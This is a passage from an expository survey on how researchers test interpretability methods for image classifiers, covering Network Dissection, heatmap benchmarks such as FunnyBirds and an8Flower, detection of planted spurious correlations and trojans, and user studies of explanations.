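Bau and colleagues compared the labels from Network Dissection with names written by people, using an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The names came from the 2014 crowd-worker study of scene networks. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images for each channel, with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The researchers kept only the channels for which raters accepted the human name. They then had the label from Network Dissection rated, and had a second group rate the human names again:

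| Convolutional layer | Channels kept | Human name accepted again | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The human names had an advantage, because raters had already accepted a name for every channel in the comparison. The second group still rejected 9% to 24% of them. The gap between the human names and Network Dissection's labels is 20 percentage points in the last layer and 45 in the first. Bau and colleagues explain that the dataset's colours and textures can describe only a minority of the channels in the first layer. In the fourth layer, the program labelled a channel "crosswalk", while a person had called it "horizontal lines". Both names fit a zebra crossing, but the human name would also fit a window blind.

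Like the annotators who found 59 parts, these raters saw only strong activations, so the 71% acceptance rate doesn't show how well the labels predict the channels' other responses. Oikarinen and colleagues compared labels with the activations of a late ResNet-50 layer on all the ImageNet validation images. Before their crowd study, they used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image, to score the labels automatically. The average correlation was 0.12 for labels from a version of Network Dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.24 for the best method that gives one concept per channel.

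They suspect that methods based on Broden did poorly because the dataset lacks concepts such as animal species, which a network trained on ImageNet needs. They add that such methods might do better on earlier layers or on a network trained on scenes, like the one Bau and colleagues used. But even the best score is low, so on this network a single concept leaves most of a typical channel's behaviour unexplained.

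### The text on the car and its wheel

In the car picture that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the strongest channel responded to the text, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the network recognised the car by its text just because the most active channel responded to text. Text does matter to some decisions, though. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and removed a channel that responded to trade signs on a white background, accuracy fell significantly for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

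*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* compares the activation of each channel in a ResNet-50 with an estimate of how much the channel raises or lowers the highest logit for each of 50,000 images. In every layer examined, fewer channels had large contributions than large activations, and some highly active positions lowered the logit. Removing 2% of a layer's channels, chosen by their contributions, greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow" but left other classes largely unaffected. This result resembles the finding of nine discriminative channels in AlexNet, although the ResNet-50 study looked for groups of channels that contribute together.

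More recently, *LINE* checked channels' labels by using an image generator to remove only the labelled object from a photograph. When the generator removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the corresponding channel in a ResNet-50 fell almost to zero. If the activation stays high, the label may be wrong, or the generator may have failed to remove the object or added an artefact.

### Beyond AlexNet

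Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated only the dataset test on other networks. The best combinations had an average precision of 26.1% for a VGG-16 trained to detect objects and 22.1% for one trained only to classify images. The figure was 24.2% for the original AlexNet and 18.1% for an AlexNet trained on scenes. The training task made at least as much difference as the choice between these two architectures.

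The manual test and the ablations covered only one AlexNet layer, so the figures of nine channels and 40% may not hold for other layers or networks. In a network with shortcut connections, removing a layer's most important channels might have a much smaller effect. Many researchers no longer treat single channels as the right units to study. They use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a layer's activations into more features than it has channels, with only a few active at a time.

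In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied such features in six vision transformers, which aren't convolutional networks. For each of 559 images, they selected the three features that contributed most to the prediction. Participants saw a synthetic image for each feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps made with random masks. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis included 377 participants.

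The median score for clicks was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Four models of similar size with more general training, such as CLIP, had medians between 71 and 80. Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although it had the lowest score for clicks. The scores didn't correlate significantly with performance on three vision tasks, but a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed with only six models.

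Colin and colleagues also found a problem with earlier comparisons between networks, in which participants chose which of two photographs would activate a unit. They replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones and kept the weakly activating examples. Participants should then have been right about half the time, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a transformer, apparently by ruling out the wrong photograph. The ResNet-50 had originally scored higher, 83% against 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline, by 27 points against 23.

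## Tests with a known answer and with users

Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they have different weaknesses, since otherwise both can be wrong in the same way. Suppose a heatmap made with black squares and another made with random dark masks both highlight the front wheel of the parked car. If the network responds to dark areas near the road as if they were the shadow under a truck, both maps contain the same error. Likewise, an inspector and Network Dissection may both label a channel "dog" because both rely on its strongest activations.

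Human expectations aren't a safe standard either. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learns to detect tumours from a small cross at the bottom of every X-ray with a tumour. A heatmap that highlights the cross is correct, but a user who expects it to highlight the tumour will think it is bad.

Researchers can avoid both problems by building the images or the network so that they know which feature determines the label, and then checking whether an explanation reveals it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) points out that "ground truth" can mean the feature that determines the label in the data or the feature that the network actually uses. The two can differ because many different networks can fit the same data. *XAI-Units* (2025)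 therefore argues that a ground truth built into the data is trustworthy only if researchers also build the network by hand. Most tests of image classifiers instead use trained networks and check in some other way what the network relies on.

### Flowers that differ in one part

Oramas and colleagues made their dataset an8Flower from a 3D model of a plant. One version has six classes that differ only in the colour of the flower. Another has 12 classes, with the six colours on either the flower or the stem. A third has two classes, one with balls on the flower and one with thorns on the stem. For each class, a program renders 40 views around the plant, then crops and rotates them to produce 1,000 images. It also makes a mask of the part that distinguishes the class.

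To score a heatmap, they cut it off at a series of thresholds, calculate the IoU with the mask at each one, and take the area under the resulting curve. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually*, report these averages, in per cent:

| Heatmap | 6 classes | 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected channels, enlarged activation maps | 16.8 | 16.1 |
| Selected channels, guided backpropagation | 21.3 | 21.9 |
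| Selected channels, guided backpropagation without the grid pattern | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Grad-CAM combined with guided backpropagation | 19.9 | 19.4 |

The first three rows select channels the same way and differ only in how they draw the heatmap. Enlarged activation maps, which inspectors and Network Dissection both use, did worst of the three. Removing the grid pattern added only about one point. The comparison doesn't include plain occlusion. The closest method it tests is Grad-CAM, which adds up the activation maps of a late layer, weighted by how sensitive the class score is to each.

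The scores look low partly because of how they are calculated. If a heatmap is zero outside the mask and its values inside are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the IoU at threshold t is 1 − t, and the area under the curve is only 50%. The mask also shows where the classes differ, which may not match the region the network uses. A network could detect the colour from a single petal, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted only that petal would score badly.

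### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure what the network uses instead of inferring it from the data. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which can form 2,592 cartoon birds, and chose 50 of these as classes. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

A program can redraw the same bird without its beak, in the same position and light. The new image shows whatever was behind the beak, with no grey square or hole. Half of the training images had parts removed at random, so a bird without a beak is not out of distribution. The importance of a part is the fall in the class score when the program leaves it out.

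The researchers combine several tests into three scores between 0 and 1:

- Completeness is high if the parts that the heatmap marks as important are enough to keep the label, if removing them changes it, and if the heatmap leaves out irrelevant parts.
- Correctness compares the order of the parts in the heatmap with their measured order of importance. It equals (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation, so a heatmap unrelated to the measured order scores about 0.5.
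- Contrastivity is the share of cases in which heatmaps for two other classes each highlight the parts that the bird shares with that class. Guessing would give 0.5.

Suppose the measured order is tail, wings, beak, feet, eyes, and the heatmap gives wings, tail, feet, beak, eyes. Four parts are one place off, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.8, and correctness is 0.9. The actual results for two convolutional networks were much lower:

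| Heatmap | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks | VGG-16 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Random masks | ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

The random masks are those of Petsiuk and colleagues, and stand in for occlusion here. On the ResNet-50, their correctness of 0.56 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.12, so the map is almost no help in judging which part matters more. Hesse and colleagues suspect that coarse methods such as random masks and Grad-CAM do poorly because the birds' parts are small. They also found that every method they tested was weak on correctness. Either the heatmaps get the relative importance of the parts wrong,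 or one number per part is too simple a description of the network.

The test favours plain occlusion, although Hesse and colleagues didn't include it. They get their reference answer by removing one part at a time and filling the gap perfectly, so it misses parts that can replace each other, just as occlusion does. A method that uses random masks can give credit to such parts, which would lower its score. The researchers acknowledge that they assume a simplified network that processes each part separately.

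Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduced the same birds to white silhouettes on black, which left 47 classes. In these images, setting a wing to black removes it without adding an unnatural colour. They scored each heatmap by the share of its total importance that matches the correct split between parts. If the correct split between wing and tail is 50:50 and the heatmap's is 70:30, the score is 0.8. No method came near 0.8 on a ResNet-50. Integrated gradients scored 0.38, random masks 0.34 and LIME 0.29.

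A second measure, on which guessing scores 0.5, reversed the ranking. LIME scored 0.93, random masks 0.57 and integrated gradients 0.51. LIME works with segments that follow the outline of the bird, so it rarely gave weight to the background, but it often chose the wrong part of the bird. The score for random masks may understate how well the method works, because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used 600 masks that each kept about a tenth of the image, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 for a ResNet-50 that each kept half.

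A known answer can also expose bad scoring methods. Domeniconi and colleagues tried a useless map that gives every pixel but two the value 0.5. It did about as well as real heatmaps on Average Drop, a common score that multiplies the image by the map and measures the loss of confidence. They then trained networks to recognise simple shapes on crowded backgrounds unrelated to the class. Average Drop had the weakest correlation, of all the scores they compared, with how well heatmaps matched the shapes.

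### A fault that somebody already suspects

People often want an explanation to check whether a network has learned something it shouldn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such faults in networks that estimate age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognise dog breeds. They did this by altering the training images of one class, either adding a hospital tag, adding stripes or blurring the background.

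They checked that each fault had taken hold by adding the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the planted class, and sound if fewer than 10% did so for any signal and class. They then compared heatmaps from four gradient-based methods, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the range over the four methods for the hospital tag:

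| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's heatmap and the true position of the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Sound network's heatmap and the position of the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Heatmaps of both networks for images without a tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag both when the network uses it (first row) and when the network ignores it (second row). For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the sound network (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71), so a user who saw the highlighted tag would have no good reason to blame the network. Plain occlusion might raise fewer false alarms, because covering a tag that the network ignores should hardly change the score, but Adebayo and colleagues didn't test it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

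The third row concerns a user who doesn't suspect the tag and has only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give this user no reliable warning. Three of the four methods had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, so the heatmaps of the two networks differed. But the user normally has only one network, with nothing to compare it with, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults of this kind.

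TCAV, which tests whether a user-defined concept raises a class score, represented the concept-dataset approach. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It detected the blur poorly even when they tested for it. When the list contained only medical concepts, the scores for the faulty and sound networks were too similar to tell apart, so the researchers would have had to think of the tag before TCAV could detect it.

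Once someone suspects the tag, a more direct test than any of these explanations is to paste it onto other images and count how many labels change. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the fault this way.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew about the possible faults, while others did not. These are the median answers:

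| Explanation shown | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had a warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Heatmaps and TCAV made people without a warning a little more cautious about it, with a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, instead of 4.

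### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a learned link between a trigger and a wrong label. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph. A smiley face, for instance, made the network label the photograph "bullfrog" in 95.8% of cases. Four were visual styles, such as jaguar fur applied to the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects, including a fork, which produced the label "cicada" in 30.8% of cases.

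The first experiment compared 16 heatmap methods on 100 photographs that contained a pasted trigger. The researchers measured how well each heatmap correlated with the trigger's position, in the ResNet-50 and in a VGG-19 with the same faults. Their baseline was an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the baseline, though five other methods, including LIME and Shapley values, did modestly better than it on average.

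This is one of the few tests with a planted answer that include plain occlusion, and its conditions favored the method. The trigger was a compact square, 64 pixels wide in training, and it determined the label almost alone, so covering it should change the score sharply. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and groups of features. Occlusion also needed photographs that already contained the trigger, which someone looking for an unsuspected fault might not have.

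Synthetic images don't have this limitation, because a program can search for an image that produces the label "bullfrog" without having seen a smiley face. The researchers tested nine methods of this kind on 1,000 people. Participants saw ten images for each fault and chose its trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and another 100 saw the images from all nine.

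No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. The best methods included two that adjust an image generator to fool the network and one of those that maximise the output for the target class. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the highest score, but not by a significant margin. No method worked for the visual styles.

Two of the nine methods resemble the manual inspection of channels. For each fault, a program doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer and recorded the effect on the target class. It then generated an image for each of the ten units that raised the target class's output most. These images helped people less than images made directly for the class output. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that many of the ten images show things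 unrelated to the trigger. Participants didn't see photographs that activated the units, though such photographs might have helped.

The eight options also made the task easier than a real search, because participants knew that there was a fault and that its trigger was on the list. Someone inspecting an ordinary network doesn't know whether it has a fault and has no list that is sure to include the trigger.

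Casper and colleagues came closer to a real search with a method called SNAFUE, which looks for natural images that fool a network:

1. Generate ten artificial patches that push photographs of one class towards another.
2. Record the activations they produce in the second-to-last layer.
3. From 265,457 natural images, some of them from Broden, take the 300 with the most similar activations.
4. Paste these into photographs of the first class, and keep the ten that raise the wrong class most.

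With this method, they found that pasting a picture of a cat into an image could make a ResNet-18 label an envelope as a carton, and that pasting in a young child could make it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. They didn't need to suspect beforehand that cats had this effect. A person is still useful for describing what the ten images have in common, and can then test that description by pasting in other cats.

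The planted tests cover the three approaches unevenly:

| Test | Occlusion | Concept dataset | Manual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| an8Flower | Stand-in: Grad-CAM | – | Stand-in: heatmaps of selected channels |
| FunnyBirds | Stand-in: random masks | – | – |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Stand-in: gradient heatmaps | Stand-in: TCAV | – |
| Casper and colleagues | Plain occlusion | – | Stand-in: synthetic images of units |

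None of them includes Network Dissection. The method would be poorly suited to finding the smiley face, because it can match a channel to smiley faces only if annotators have outlined smiley faces in its dataset.

### Can users tell a right prediction from a wrong one?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on nearly 1,000 people. Two were heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches. The other two came from networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. The researchers left out methods that explain channels because they wanted to study how people use explanations of single decisions.

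In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. Participants were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

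The users still liked having explanations, and would give them up only for a network that was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. How much users like an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps them.

The heatmaps may have been faithful despite the low score. If a network mistakes one bird for another because of the bird's red head, a faithful heatmap for the wrong species will highlight the head and look reasonable. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to other parts of the design, arguing that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable and that HIVE hides information that the example-based networks use.

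### Can users predict what the network will do?

Several recent studies measure whether people recognise concepts. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They also described each concept in one or two words, so the researchers could check whether their descriptions were similar. *FaCT* (2025) combines manual inspection with heatmaps. Its 38 participants saw the ten images that most activated a concept or channel, either plain or with heatmaps, and nobody saw both versions of the same concept. Such studies can show whether a concept is clear to people, but a clear concept may have little influence on the network's decisions.

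Asking people to predict the network's decisions is a stricter test. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants first study images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predict its answers for new images without any help. They are told to focus on what the network will answer rather than what they think is correct. A control group sees no explanations.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a study of this kind with 1,150 participants, testing heatmaps in three scenarios. In one, participants tried to discover a bias in a network that recognises huskies. In another, they had to work out how a network sorted images that untrained people find hard to tell apart. How much a given heatmap method helped varied widely between the scenarios, so a method that exposes a bias may not help with a different task.

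*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the procedure. Participants saw five training images with the network's predictions, and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. One group saw uninformative explanations during training, to test whether any extra picture would improve people's answers by making them pay more attention. This group predicted the network's decisions less well than people who had seen no explanations.
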